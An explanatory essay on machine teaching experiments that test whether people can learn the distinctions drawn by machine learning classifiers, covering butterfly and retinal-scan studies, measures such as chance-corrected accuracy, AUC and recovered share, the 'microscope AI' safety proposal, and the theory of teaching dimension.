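# Teaching experiments as a test of whether people can learn the concepts of machine learning models

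## What is a machine teaching experiment, and what does it test?

In a machine teaching experiment, an algorithm, in place of a human teacher, chooses the examples from which people learn to sort things into categories. The things are usually images, such as photographs of animals or medical scans. The participants then sort new images without help, and their accuracy indicates how much they learned. Much of this work aims to improve training for naturalists, medical students or the crowdworkers who label data. The same method can also test whether people can learn the distinctions that a machine learning model draws among the images it was trained on. Some of these may be distinctions that no person has ever drawn.

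### A run with butterflies

In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) ran a typical experiment on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants learned to name five species of butterfly. The Monarch and the Viceroy look very similar, the Queen looks the same as them from underneath, and the Red Admiral and the Cabbage White are easy to tell from the rest. Participants saw one photograph at a time, picked a name from a list and then saw the correct answer. In some groups the answer came with a heat map, an overlay marking the parts of the photograph that contributed most to a neural network's decision. After 20 photographs, participants named another 20 without feedback, and their score on those was the result.

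The teaching set is the 20 photographs with feedback, in the order they were shown. The held-out test is the 20 photographs without feedback. None of the test photographs had appeared during teaching, so remembering particular photographs didn't help. The neural network is a classifier, a program that assigns a category to an item. It was trained on most of a collection of 2,224 butterfly photographs, each with its species on record. The recorded species is the photograph's true label, which may differ from the category the network assigns if the network is wrong.

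To choose a teaching set, an algorithm needs a learner model, which is an assumption about how people change their minds. Mac Aodha and colleagues assumed that a person holds one rule at a time and keeps it until an answer contradicts it. The person then switches to another rule, and is less likely to pick one that has already failed. The rules this imaginary person can hold make up the hypothesis space, which here contained 100 simple rules built from the network's measurements of the photographs. The algorithm then built the teaching set one image at a time, always adding the image that should most reduce the imaginary person's errors.

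People taught with the full method named 68.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 65.2% for people who saw randomly chosen photographs and no heat maps. On a test of 20 photographs, that difference is less than one photograph, though the same comparison with retinal scans gave a gap of about 21 percentage points. Every group did far better than the 20% expected from guessing among five species. How much of this they learned during the session is less clear, because all the groups received some teaching and anyone who already knew a Cabbage White started with an advantage. The figures are therefore useful for comparing ways of teaching, but they are a poor measure of the total amount learned.

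### Labels, outputs and features

The participants learned the true labels, so the 68% does not measure the share of the network's knowledge that passed to them. The network supplied the heat maps and helped to choose the photographs, but the correct answer on every trial came from the dataset. Mac Aodha and colleagues also removed from the teaching pool any photograph that the best rule in their hypothesis space got wrong, so participants never studied a case in which that rule conflicted with the dataset's label.

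An experiment can instead teach a machine concept, a distinction that a trained model makes among its inputs, whether or not people have a word for it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) defines a machine concept as a property whose value, for any input, depends on some function of the machine. Its examples range from the familiar (the model refuses to answer) to the foreign ("neuron 1383 fires"). The paper proposes testing whether a person understands such a concept by asking them to predict it on new inputs and comparing their predictions with what the machine does. The definition covers both the model's outputs, including its mistakes, and single features inside the model, meaning patterns of internal activity that only some inputs set off.

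When people have to predict a model's output, knowing what a picture shows can mislead them. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) asked 160 people which of two categories an image network had assigned to a photograph. The network had classified one photograph of an accordion as a vacuum cleaner and another as a breastplate, so a participant who answered "accordion" would be wrong. Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the network would answer as they did. The paper's regression coefficients imply that their predictions were roughly 97% correct where the network was right, but about 26% correct on photographs chosen because networks confidently misclassify them. Heat maps raised the 26% to about 49%, and example images raised it to about 35%, though both somewhat reduced accuracy where the network was right. The explanations therefore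 made people less likely to assume that the network would agree with them, but did not make their predictions on the misclassified photographs better than the 50% expected from guessing.

In that study, each photograph came with an explanation, so people could use the explanations while making their predictions. *I-CEE* (2023) describes an experiment closer to a teaching experiment, in which 100 people studied 20 of an image classifier's decisions with explanations, then answered 15 questions about which label it would give to new photographs of birds.

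People can often predict a classifier's output without having learned anything about the classifier. If it labels a bird correctly, anyone who knows the species can predict that label. If a person and a model each name 90% of the test images correctly, they must agree on at least 80% of the images, however different their reasons. Testing whether someone has learned the model, and not just the birds, therefore requires images that the model gets wrong. Shen and Huang (2020) used such images in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* They showed 150 crowdworkers an image with its correct label and asked which wrong label the classifier had produced. Visual explanations lowered the workers' accuracy by roughly 10%. By contrast, Folke and colleagues found a year later that heat maps helped with errors.

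When the concept is a feature inside the model, participants usually have no familiar label for it. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), participants saw nine photographs that strongly activate one feature of a vision model, along with heat maps and a synthetic image. They then clicked where they thought the feature would respond in a new photograph. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) taught four chess grandmasters concepts extracted from inside a chess program.

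Only experiments that teach a model's outputs or features directly test whether people can learn what the model has learned, because only those experiments use the model to determine which answers are correct. Most machine teaching experiments teach true labels instead, but they still provide indirect evidence. If a model is nearly always right, its outputs are nearly the same as the true labels, so people who learn the labels can classify examples much as the model does, though possibly by a different method. And because the heat maps are generated from the model, any improvement they produce is evidence that people can see and use something the model relied on.

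That second inference needs a comparison group who study the same examples unaided. Under the definition in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), a learning system can qualify as "ultra strong" only if people who have studied its explanations do better on new cases than people who have studied only the examples. According to the paper's title, explanations from large language models "do not yet suffice" for one task, a strategy of active learning (deciding which example to ask about next). Even a clear success by this standard would not show that people had learned the model's rule, since a person can score well on true labels by using an older, human rule.

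### Learning from a model instead of deploying it

Part of the interest in machine concepts comes from a proposal in AI safety. Chris Olah, who in 2019 led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, suggested using a trained model as a kind of microscope. Evan Hubinger described the idea that year in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Most plans for advanced AI involve agents, systems that take actions in the world. Under Olah's alternative, researchers would train a model to predict some body of data, look inside it to find out what it had learned, and use that knowledge to decide what to do. Olah gave the example of Google Translate, which people can use for its translations, whereas a microscope would give them an interface to all the linguistic knowledge it implicitly contains. In a comment on the post, Olah called it a "pretty accurate description" of his views and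 credited the term "microscope AI" to Nick Cammarata.

Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) reduces microscope AI to two steps. The first is to train a predictive model while checking that it performs no optimization, that is, no search for the best way to achieve some goal. The second is to work out what the model has learned about the data and let that understanding guide human decisions. The appeal is that nobody has to build a powerful agent. The price is that whatever the model has learned must pass through a human head before it does any good. (The 2019 post leaves room for an automated user of the insights. The 2020 version does not dwell on that.)

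Hubinger was therefore most unsure whether "enhanced human understanding alone" could do the work people would otherwise want agents to do. He thought it might for a small number of high-level decisions where it is easy to keep a person involved, but would not for fine motor control or large numbers of small decisions. Olah himself considered microscopes unlikely to compete with agents.

A machine teaching experiment tests Hubinger's second step on a small scale. If people cannot learn the distinctions a model makes, even from examples chosen for that purpose, then examining its internals will do little to improve their decisions. Daniel Filan's review of the 2019 post gave Go as a discouraging early example. By then, superhuman programs had been available to players at home for a couple of years, and players had learned a good deal from the programs' moves and win probabilities. But Filan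 knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking at the programs' internals, and he could not tell whether this was for lack of trying. The chess study by Schut and colleagues later tried to get new knowledge from a program's internals.

### Two expectations

Olah's forecast of how interpretability changes as models improve contains both current views on whether people can understand machine concepts. In his account, very simple models are easy to interpret. Somewhat larger ones are harder, he supposed, because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused substitutes. Better models have crisper concepts, and he had found the image network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue up to about human-level performance, after which the concepts would stay crisp but become "quite alien".

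Someone who trusts the rising part of the curve will expect good models to converge on concepts that people can learn. They would argue that the world has a definite structure, that any good predictor has to capture it, and that human concepts already capture a lot of it. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) gives a modern version of the first half of this argument. It holds that as neural networks grow, their internal representations become more alike, even between image networks and text networks.

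Later work has narrowed the claim. Gröger and colleagues re-examined it in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the growth in overall similarity largely disappeared once they corrected for the similarity that model size alone produces. Larger models still agreed more on which items lie closest to a given item, but not on how far away those items are. Even the agreement on closest items is disputed, because it collapses on larger sets of test items. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes the collapse at least partly to how the measure works.

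Agreement about neighbours may be the part that matters for teaching, since learning a category from examples is largely learning which things belong together. But all of this is agreement among models. The hypothesis also assumes that human concepts lie close to whatever the models share, and that assumption needs separate evidence.

The opposite expectation, that people will be unable to learn some machine concepts, starts from systems that already outperform people. Schut and colleagues allow that a machine's advantage may come from computing power, but they suspect that part of it is knowledge humans lack. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for human concepts inside a network that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could detect ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early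 layers, but by layer 15 of 18 accuracy was typically 50 to 65%, not far above guessing. They conclude that the network drifts toward "alien representations" as its performance improves. The data don't fully support this conclusion, because they compare layers of one network rather than weaker networks with stronger ones. Difficulty finding human concepts in the late layers also doesn't show that people couldn't learn the concepts that are there.

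Colin and colleagues tested 377 people on features from six vision models. On a scale where 50 is chance, participants scored 86 at locating the features of a conventional model trained on labelled images, and between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose models of matching size. The newer models were therefore not easier to understand, which counts against the simple form of the convergence view. People could still understand them to some extent, since every score was well above chance.

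It is still unclear whether more capable models are harder to understand. The correlation between the models' accuracy on a standard image benchmark and the participants' scores was −0.48, which was not significant, but with only six models, even a correlation of 0.84 was barely significant. A smaller result shows why researchers test people instead of asking them whether they understand. Participants felt most confident when describing the features of a model called DINOv2, even though people located that model's features least accurately and agreed on them least.

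The two expectations may also conflict less than they seem to. A reader asked Olah where the Go program AlphaGo Zero would fall on his curve. In an answer he called "wild speculation", Olah hoped that people could still understand its abstractions with effort, and expected those of more advanced models to take "more and more effort to understand". On this view, concepts usually differ in how much effort they take to learn, rather than being simply in or out of reach, and the number of examples a person needs is part of that effort.

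## How is the learnability of a concept measured?

Most measures of learnability start from held-out accuracy, the percentage of held-out test questions that participants answer correctly. An answer is correct if it matches the true label or the model's output, depending on which the experiment taught.

### Accuracy and chance

A score of 50% is worthless with two categories and respectable with five. Researchers therefore often subtract the chance level, c, from the human accuracy, H, to get the accuracy above chance, H − c. Dividing by the largest possible margin puts every task on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect):

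(H − c) / (1 − c)

Rescaling accuracy to account for guessing can change which of two results looks better. When Mac Aodha and colleagues taught true labels with their full method, learners scored 68.3% on butterflies and 72.4% on retinal scans. But a guess is less likely to be right among five butterfly species than among three diagnoses, so the rescaled scores are 0.60 for butterflies and 0.59 for retinal scans.

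The size of a reported gain also depends on whether it is measured from zero or from chance. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) taught people the true labels of moths, skin lesions and colon tissue, using an algorithm that starts learners on easier, artificially enhanced images. The 72% gain they report for skin lesions is the increase in the margin above chance. Accuracy rose from 38% to 47%, and guessing among the four kinds of lesion gives 25%, so the margin grew from about 13 points to about 22.

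A ratio of raw accuracies makes gains look smaller than a ratio of margins above chance does. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), participants studied images with a model's decisions, and some also saw explanations in the form of heat maps. They then predicted the model's decisions on new images without heat maps. The paper's measure, Utility-K, is the accuracy of people who studied K examples with explanations, divided by the accuracy of people who studied the same examples without them. When the model was sorting huskies from wolves, people who had studied 15 examples with the best kind of heat map scored 84.1%, compared with 62.9% for people without heat maps. That is a ratio of 1.34, or a gain of 34%. Chance was 50%, so the margin above chance rose from 12.9 points to 34.1, which is a gain of 164% by Talbot and colleagues' method.

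### Examples, time and memory

A learning curve plots held-out accuracy against the number of examples studied. It also gives the number of examples people need to reach a set accuracy, which is usually larger than the theoretical minimum. In their 2021 study, Colin and colleagues tested people after 5, 10 and 15 examples. These are the scores for predicting how the model sorted leaves from two plant families:

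| What people saw with the examples | After 5 | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heat maps | 70.1% | 76.8% | 78.6% |
| Maps unrelated to the model | 72.0% | 78.0% | 80.2% |
| The most useful heat maps | 83.2% | 88.7% | 82.4% |

If the target is 80%, people with the most useful heat maps needed five examples, and people without heat maps needed more than 15. But people with the unrelated maps also reached 80%, although they scored only 1.6 points more than people with no maps. The whole curve is more informative than a threshold, which can make a trivial difference look like the difference between success and failure. The drop from 88.7% to 82.4% may well be noise, since each test had only seven new images and each group had about 30 people.

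Accuracy during teaching can also be plotted as a curve, but the curve depends on both learning and the difficulty of the images. In the experiments by Talbot and colleagues, accuracy rose and then fell during training because the algorithm moved on to harder images and enhanced them less, not because people forgot what they had learned. The researchers avoided this problem in the final test by using randomly selected, unaltered images.

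Training time is a useful measure alongside accuracy. Everyone in the moth experiment completed 128 training trials, but people taught with the algorithm took 11.1 minutes on average, compared with 14.0 for the control group, and then scored higher. Time alone is harder to interpret, since people may finish quickly either because the task is easy or because they have stopped trying. Colin and colleagues found no trend linking time to the usefulness of heat maps. People were fastest with one kind of heat map for both dogs and leaves, but it was the most useful kind only for dogs.

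Retention is how much of what people learned remains after a delay. One measure is accuracy above chance on the delayed test divided by accuracy above chance on the immediate test. With two categories, chance is 50%, so someone who falls from 70% to 60% has kept half of what they learned. Mac Aodha and colleagues and Talbot and colleagues tested people straight after teaching, so their scores don't measure retention. Colin and colleagues' participants needed to remember even less, because they could look back at the last five examples during the test. Perceptual learning must last by definition, so none of these results can establish it.

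### Comparing people with models

A classifier usually gives each image a score, such as its estimated probability of disease. Researchers often summarise these scores with the AUC, the probability that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one. People don't report such scores, but a two-alternative forced-choice test measures the same probability for them.

Suppose a single number can represent how diseased each scan looks to a trainee. Her numbers are 9, 7 and 4 for three diseased scans, and 6, 4 and 2 for three healthy ones. When she is shown one diseased scan and one healthy scan, she picks the one with the higher number as diseased. If the numbers are equal, she guesses, which earns half a point on average.

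| | Healthy: 6 | Healthy: 4 | Healthy: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased: 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diseased: 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diseased: 4 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

Over all nine pairs she can expect 7.5 correct answers, or 83%. That is also the AUC of her impressions, because both calculations count the pairs in which the diseased scan has the higher number. If a model gives the same diseased scans 0.97, 0.60 and 0.58, and the healthy ones 0.59, 0.30 and 0.10, it orders eight of the nine pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.89. The trainee's numbers and the model's are on different scales, but AUC depends only on their order, so her 83% and its 0.89 are comparable.

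The "area" in AUC is the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of diseased scans caught against the share of healthy scans wrongly flagged when every scan above the threshold is called diseased. *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* contains a short proof that this area equals the proportion correct in a forced choice. In the example, each healthy scan can serve as a threshold. Two-thirds of the diseased scans lie above 6, five-sixths lie above 4 (counting the tie as half), and all of them lie above 2. The area is the average of these three fractions, which is again 83%.

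The proof does not require the scores to follow a bell curve or any other particular shape, as Hanley and McNeil (1982) stress in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. Their example uses one reader's ratings of 109 brain scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale. There are 2,958 possible pairs of one normal and one abnormal scan, and the reader scored 2,642 points on them, an AUC of 0.893. The reader judged the scans one at a time, but the same impressions should give about 89% correct answers if the reader had to pick the abnormal scan from random pairs. Coarse ratings produce many ties and so tend to understate the area slightly. A smooth curve fitted to the same data gave 0.911.

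The equivalence depends on the person having the same impression of a scan whether they see it alone or in a pair. Seeing two scans side by side might reveal a difference they would miss if they saw each one alone, and someone who favours the left-hand scan will score below their AUC.

Forced choice also removes a problem with judging items one at a time. *Visual processing* points out that people who are reluctant to report something on weak evidence get a lower proportion correct than people willing to guess. If the trainee above calls a scan diseased only when her impression exceeds 8, she gets four of the six right. If she lowers that threshold to 6.5, she gets five right, though she knows no more about the scans.

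For the same reason, the right comparison for a forced-choice score is the model's AUC, not its accuracy on single images. The two can differ a lot. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reports an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5% for the same model in the same internal test.

### How noisy is a short test?

Suppose a person's true accuracy is 65%, meaning that she would get 65% right on an endless supply of test images. If p is her true accuracy and n the number of images, the standard error of her score is

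√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20) ≈ 0.107

for a test of 20 images, or about 11 percentage points. With two categories, she has roughly one chance in eight of scoring 50% or less. Someone who guesses throughout has about the same chance of scoring 65% or more. Twenty images are therefore too few to settle whether a particular person has learned. Halving the error takes four times as many images.

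Averaging over 40 learners, about the number in each of Mac Aodha and colleagues' groups, reduces the error to 1.7 points if all 40 have the same true accuracy. But in pilot experiments by Talbot and colleagues, scores within a group had a standard deviation of roughly 10 points, though part of that spread was noise. If true accuracies had a standard deviation of the full 10 points, the average of 40 learners on a 20-image test would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, and the difference between two such groups would have a standard error of about 3.3. By that estimate, the 3-point advantage that Mac Aodha and colleagues found with butterflies is less than one standard error, and the 21-point advantage they found with retinal scans is more than six.

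An average also doesn't show who learned. With two categories, a mean accuracy of 65% could come from 40 people who each learned a little, or from 12 who learned perfectly and 28 who guessed. These have very different implications for whether humans can learn the concept.

Adding learners also does not average out the peculiarities of a teaching set. Mac Aodha and colleagues gave each learner a different random set of test images, but everyone taught by their algorithm saw the same 20 teaching images in the same order. When they taught the true labels of three Chinese characters, the fourth image was so unusual that the vast majority got it wrong, and the researchers suspected that it had misled people about that character. Learners taught with this sequence scored 46%, compared with 59% for people who saw random images with heat maps. Testing more learners would have given a more precise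 estimate of that sequence's effect, but would not have shown whether another sequence from the same algorithm would have done better.

Scores on small subsets of a test are noisier still. For the active-learning task in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, people answered five questions on each of three kinds of problem, such as finding a clog in a system of pipes. If each answer were scored as right or wrong, a person with a true accuracy of 65% would have a standard error of 21 percentage points on five questions. On the pipe problems, quick readers with high baseline scores did better than people who had studied alone, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.052) and appeared only in an analysis limited to the difficult questions. This is weak evidence that the explanations helped.

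### Why scores from different studies are hard to compare

Easy items can inflate a score even after it is corrected for chance. If the five butterfly species are equally common in the test, someone who recognises only the two distinctive ones and guesses among the rest will score 60%. The reported 68.3% is 48 points above blind guessing, but only about 8 points above this strategy. When the target is a model's outputs, the easy items are the ones the model gets right. Colin and colleagues therefore included equal numbers of right and wrong decisions in their tests on dogs and foxes, so that someone who always named the true animal would score 50%.

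Studies also differ in how much teaching participants receive and how well they are motivated to learn. Participants studied 15 examples in the 2021 experiments by Colin and colleagues, 20 in those by Mac Aodha and colleagues, and 128 in those by Talbot and colleagues. Mac Aodha and colleagues thought longer teaching would probably have raised participants' scores, up to the limit of people's attention. They assumed their participants were motivated but acknowledged that some might not have been. Talbot and colleagues paid at least $15 an hour, plus a bonus that increased with test accuracy. A low score after only 20 examples, with no bonus on offer, is therefore weak evidence that a concept is hard to learn.

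Researchers usually discard data from people who weren't paying attention, but the rules vary and can be strict. Colin and colleagues excluded anyone who made a mistake in a practice session, a quiz on the instructions or a set of questions whose answers were still available on the page. They analysed data from 723 of 1,150 participants. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used the same three-stage screening in a later experiment on predicting a model's outputs for leaves, which makes the two sets of results easier to compare. Talbot and colleagues instead required people to pass a test on telling two species of turtle apart before the main task. Screening removes careless answers, but it may also remove slow learners, and the resulting averages describe people who are good at such tasks.

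Participants who drop out can bias a comparison between groups. Nine people withdrew from the moth experiment, six of them from the control group, more than its share. If those who withdrew were learning the least, the control group's average was too high, and the experiment understated the benefit of the algorithm.

### Recovered share

To compare people with a model directly, one can divide the human margin above chance by the model's margin on the same task. This is the recovered share:

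recovered share = (H − c) / (M − c)

Here M is the model's accuracy, or its AUC if the people made forced choices. Suppose people reach 65% in a forced choice, where chance is 50%. If the model is weak, with an AUC of 0.70, their recovered share is 15/20, or 75%. If the model is strong, with an AUC of 0.95, their share is only 15/45, or 33%, even though they know just as much.

Which model to use depends on the question. The model that supplied the teaching material is the right choice for measuring how much of its ability people acquired. The strongest available model is better for measuring how much of the information in the images people can use, because a weak model may have missed most of that information. If the experiment teaches a model's outputs, M is 1 by definition, and the formula reduces to the rescaled accuracy (H − c)/(1 − c).

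The choice matters in practice. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained a model to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, and listed AUCs for this task from 0.72 to 0.97 across four studies. Their own model's AUC was 0.728 (95% confidence interval 0.667 to 0.789). For the imaginary people at 65%, that uncertainty alone would mean the recovered share could be between 52% and 90%.

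The published AUCs also come from different collections of photographs, and a model's score can differ considerably between collections. The accuracy of the model in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from an outside clinic. A recovered share is therefore reliable only if the people and the model are tested on the same images.

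## How many examples does a concept need in theory?

A learning curve shows how many examples people needed in practice. That number can be compared with a minimum from learning theory, the number that would be enough if the teacher chose the examples perfectly and the learner reasoned perfectly. Goldman and Kearns (1992) called this minimum the teaching dimension in *On the Complexity of Teaching*. The mathematics is the same whether the teacher is teaching true labels or a model's outputs, because it requires only that every item have a correct answer.

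Their learner starts with a hypothesis space that contains the correct rule, and crosses out every rule that contradicts a labelled example. The lesson is over when one rule remains. For a single rule, the minimum is the size of the smallest set of labelled examples that fits that rule and no other. The teaching dimension of a whole hypothesis space is the minimum for its hardest rule:

TD(H) = max over rules h in H of (size of the smallest teaching set for h)

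### A threshold on a line

A line of 1,000 numbered positions has 1,001 possible rules of the form "everything from this position onwards is positive", counting the one that makes no position positive. If the first positive position is 638, a teacher needs only two examples, 637 as a negative and 638 as a positive, because only one rule fits both.

A learner without a teacher can ask about the middle of the line, use the answer to discard half the rules, and then ask about the middle of what is left. Ten questions are enough, because ten halvings can separate 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules. A learner who sees random positions cannot be sure of the rule until both 637 and 638 have appeared, which takes 1,500 draws on average if positions can repeat.

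| Who picks the examples | 1,000 positions | 1,000,000 positions |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher | 2 | 2 |
| The learner, by asking | 10 | 20 |
| Chance | about 1,500 | about 1,500,000 |

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) makes the same comparison for a continuous line. To place the threshold within a thousandth of the line's length, a learner needs roughly 1,000 examples if they are random, about 10 if the learner chooses which points to ask about, and 2 if a teacher chooses them.

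The learner needs most of the 1,500 draws only to be certain exactly where the threshold is. After 20 random examples, a learner who puts the threshold midway between the nearest negative and positive positions will be off by about 25 positions on average, and so will label 97 or 98% of the line correctly. Held-out tests measure accuracy, not certainty, so even a perfect teacher's advantage would look much smaller in an experiment than 2 examples against 1,500.

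### Rules that are hard to teach

Goldman and Kearns also describe a hypothesis space in which a teacher can hardly help. On the same line, one rule says that every position is positive, and each of the other 1,000 rules makes an exception for a different position. To teach "every position but 412", the teacher only has to show that 412 is negative. But to teach "every position", she has to show all 1,000, because each positive example rules out only the rule that has its exception there. This space also has 1,001 rules, but its teaching dimension is 1,000 instead of 2.

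The rule "every position is positive" causes all the difficulty. Without it, the teaching dimension falls to 1. For such cases, Goldman and Kearns suggest teaching an easy neighbouring rule and then listing the items on which the two rules differ. Here the teacher could teach "every position but 412" and then tell the learner that 412 is positive too.

However, this rule, the hardest to teach, is about the easiest to score well on in a held-out test. A learner who wrongly believes in an exception is wrong about one position in 1,000, and so scores 99.9% before the lesson begins. A large teaching dimension therefore does not predict low accuracy, because it may mean only that the last few alternatives to the correct rule are nearly identical to it.

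The usual measure of how many random examples a learner needs for good accuracy is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of items that the rules in a space can label in every possible way. It is 1 for both the thresholds and the single exceptions, so it does not distinguish the two spaces.

Many everyday categories require several features at once, and these fall between the two extremes. If r of the n features matter, the teaching dimension is the smaller of r + 2 and n + 1. This result is from Goldman and Kearns, and *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* quotes it to show how powerful good teaching can be. Suppose a mushroom is poisonous if it has white gills, a ring on the stem and a cup at the base. The teacher shows two poisonous mushrooms that share these three features and differ in everything else, which rules out every other feature. She then shows three harmless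 ones, each lacking a different one of the three features, to prove that each feature is necessary. These five examples are enough whether the mushrooms have 10 features or 1,000.

Other rules are easy to write down but impractical to teach by example. *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio, 2001) proves that formulas built only from "and" and "or" can require exponentially many examples, even when the formulas are reasonably short. A person who can't learn such a rule from pictures might still understand it if it were stated in a sentence.

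### Teaching as an optimisation with two levels

Perfect learning from the fewest examples is only one possible goal. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, described a more general problem as the inverse of machine learning. Machine learning starts with a training set and finds a model, while machine teaching starts with a model and finds a training set that will produce it. The 2018 overview writes this as one optimisation inside another:

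minimise over D: risk(θ̂) + η × cost(D)

where θ̂ = the rule the learner arrives at after studying D

D is the teaching set. The risk measures how far the learner's final rule falls short of what the teacher wanted, for instance by its error rate on new items. The cost may be the number of examples, or a sum that gives more weight to more tiring examples. The weight η sets how much error the teacher will accept to save effort. The learner solves the inner problem, on the second line. The teacher solves the outer problem, so she must predict what the learner would conclude from any set she might show.

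The teaching dimension is the special case in which the teacher minimises the number of examples, and the risk is zero if only the correct rule fits the examples and infinite otherwise. A teacher can also fix the number of examples and minimise the risk, as Mac Aodha and colleagues did when they limited themselves to 20 photographs.

Finding the smallest teaching set is hard even for a computer. Each example eliminates some of the wrong rules, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together eliminate all of them. Goldman and Kearns showed that this is equivalent to set cover, a classic problem with no known fast exact method. Practical algorithms therefore search for teaching sets that are nearly the smallest.

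### The same concept with a different learner

A concept's teaching dimension depends on the learner, because the inner problem describes a particular learner. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with learners who estimate the slope of a line through the origin. Suppose the correct slope is 1, and the teacher shows a single point, x = 1 and y = 2. A learner who draws the line through the point gets a slope of 2. Other learners use ridge regression, a standard method that pulls estimates towards zero. Their estimate is xy/(x² + λ), where λ is the strength of the pull. This gives the correct slope of 1 when λ = 1, but ⅔ when λ = 2.

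The point that works for λ = 1 is not on the true line. The teacher exaggerates because she knows the learner will shrink the estimate, and truthful points alone would never bring that estimate to 1. Zhu and colleagues describe such a teacher as lying and note that the practice may raise ethical questions in education.

How a learner chooses among rules that fit equally well can matter even more. On a continuous line, infinitely many thresholds lie between any negative example and any positive one, so a learner that only eliminates rules can never narrow them down to one. A support vector machine, a common type of classifier, puts the boundary midway between the closest positive and negative examples, so two examples can teach it an exact threshold. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) extended the theory to learners that, like this one, settle on a single rule.

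Learners also need fewer examples if they know the teacher is trying to help. Suppose a learner facing the single-exception rules assumes that a helpful teacher would point out any exception. If the teacher points out none, the learner concludes that every position is positive, and the teaching dimension falls from 1,000 to 1. The problem for the theory is that the teacher and learner could agree on a code in which the first item stands for the first rule, the second item for the second rule, and so on. Any rule would then take one example, but the learner would learn nothing from the labels.

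Theorists have worked out conditions that forbid such codes but allow honest cooperation. One version, non-clashing teaching, requires that no two rules both fit the combined examples used to teach them. It needs the fewest examples of any method that presents its examples as a set and meets the most widely accepted condition. Khazaliya and Kuske (2026) say in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* that it is still unknown whether non-clashing teaching ever needs more examples than the VC dimension. They proved that it never does for one family of concepts, each consisting of a point in a flat network and its immediate neighbours. Two examples are always enough to teach each of these concepts, but deciding whether one is enough is computationally hard.

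### When the teacher does not know the learner

A teacher of people rarely knows which rules the learners are considering. Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching a black-box learner*, worked out how this affects the number of examples needed. In one of their examples, each item has k measurements, all above zero for positive items and all below zero for negative ones. The learner tries to find the threshold on only one measurement, and the teacher does not know which one.

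If she knew which measurement the learner relies on, she would need two examples, the positive and negative items closest to zero on that measurement. But a different pair is closest on each measurement. If she leaves out any item, a learner who relies on the measurement where that item is closest to zero may set the threshold slightly wrong and misclassify it. She therefore has to show all 2k items. With 1,000 measurements, she needs 2,000 examples instead of 2.

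The teacher can recover much of this loss by testing the learner as she goes. In the algorithm by Dasgupta and colleagues, the learner labels every item, the teacher finds the mistakes, and she gives the correct answers for a few items, favouring those that the learner has repeatedly got wrong. If the best possible teaching set has t examples, the number she uses is at most on the order of

t × log(number of items) × log(number of rules)

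For the line of 1,000 positions, where t is 2, the full formula gives an average of at most about 210 examples if the teacher accepts a 10% risk of failure. This upper limit is loose, and it applies to a teacher who knows nothing about the rules except the maximum number there could be.

The method worked well on machines: from an artificial dataset of 4,000 points, it chose 19 that trained a classifier to within a percentage point of its accuracy when trained on all 4,000. People would find the method exhausting, because in the example of the line, the teacher might need 22 rounds of testing with 1,000 questions each. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm suits machines better than humans. They also proved that some of this burden is unavoidable. If the teacher knows nothing about the hypothesis space, every item has to appear in either the lesson or a test, since the learner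 might be wrong about that item alone.

A teacher can do better if it knows how the learner learns, even if it doesn't know what the learner currently believes. In *Towards Black-Box Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu and colleagues (2018) let such a teacher estimate the learner's progress with exams, and proved that the learner could then improve faster than it would without a teacher. Researchers who run experiments with people often assume what the learner might believe instead. Mac Aodha and colleagues, for example, assumed a set of 100 rules that a person might hold. If the assumption is wrong, a teaching set that is the best possible for the assumed learner may not suit the people being taught.

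### Why people need more than the minimum

Unlike the ideal learner, people sometimes misjudge whether an example fits a rule, and the smallest teaching sets often consist of the examples they are most likely to misjudge. If the 1,000 positions were shades of grey, the teacher's two examples would be neighbouring shades that nobody could tell apart.

*Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) calculates the effect of such mistakes. In its example, a learner is choosing between two rules, and either of two items would be enough to identify the correct one if the learner made no mistakes. But the learner has a 10% chance of misapplying each rule to the easier item and a 20% chance with the harder one. Taught with the harder item alone, the learner ends up with the correct rule as the clear favourite 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). The easier item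 alone gives 81%, and both together give 89%. On the same assumptions, three different items with the easier item's error rate would give about 98%, so a concept that needs one example in theory needs three for reasonable confidence.

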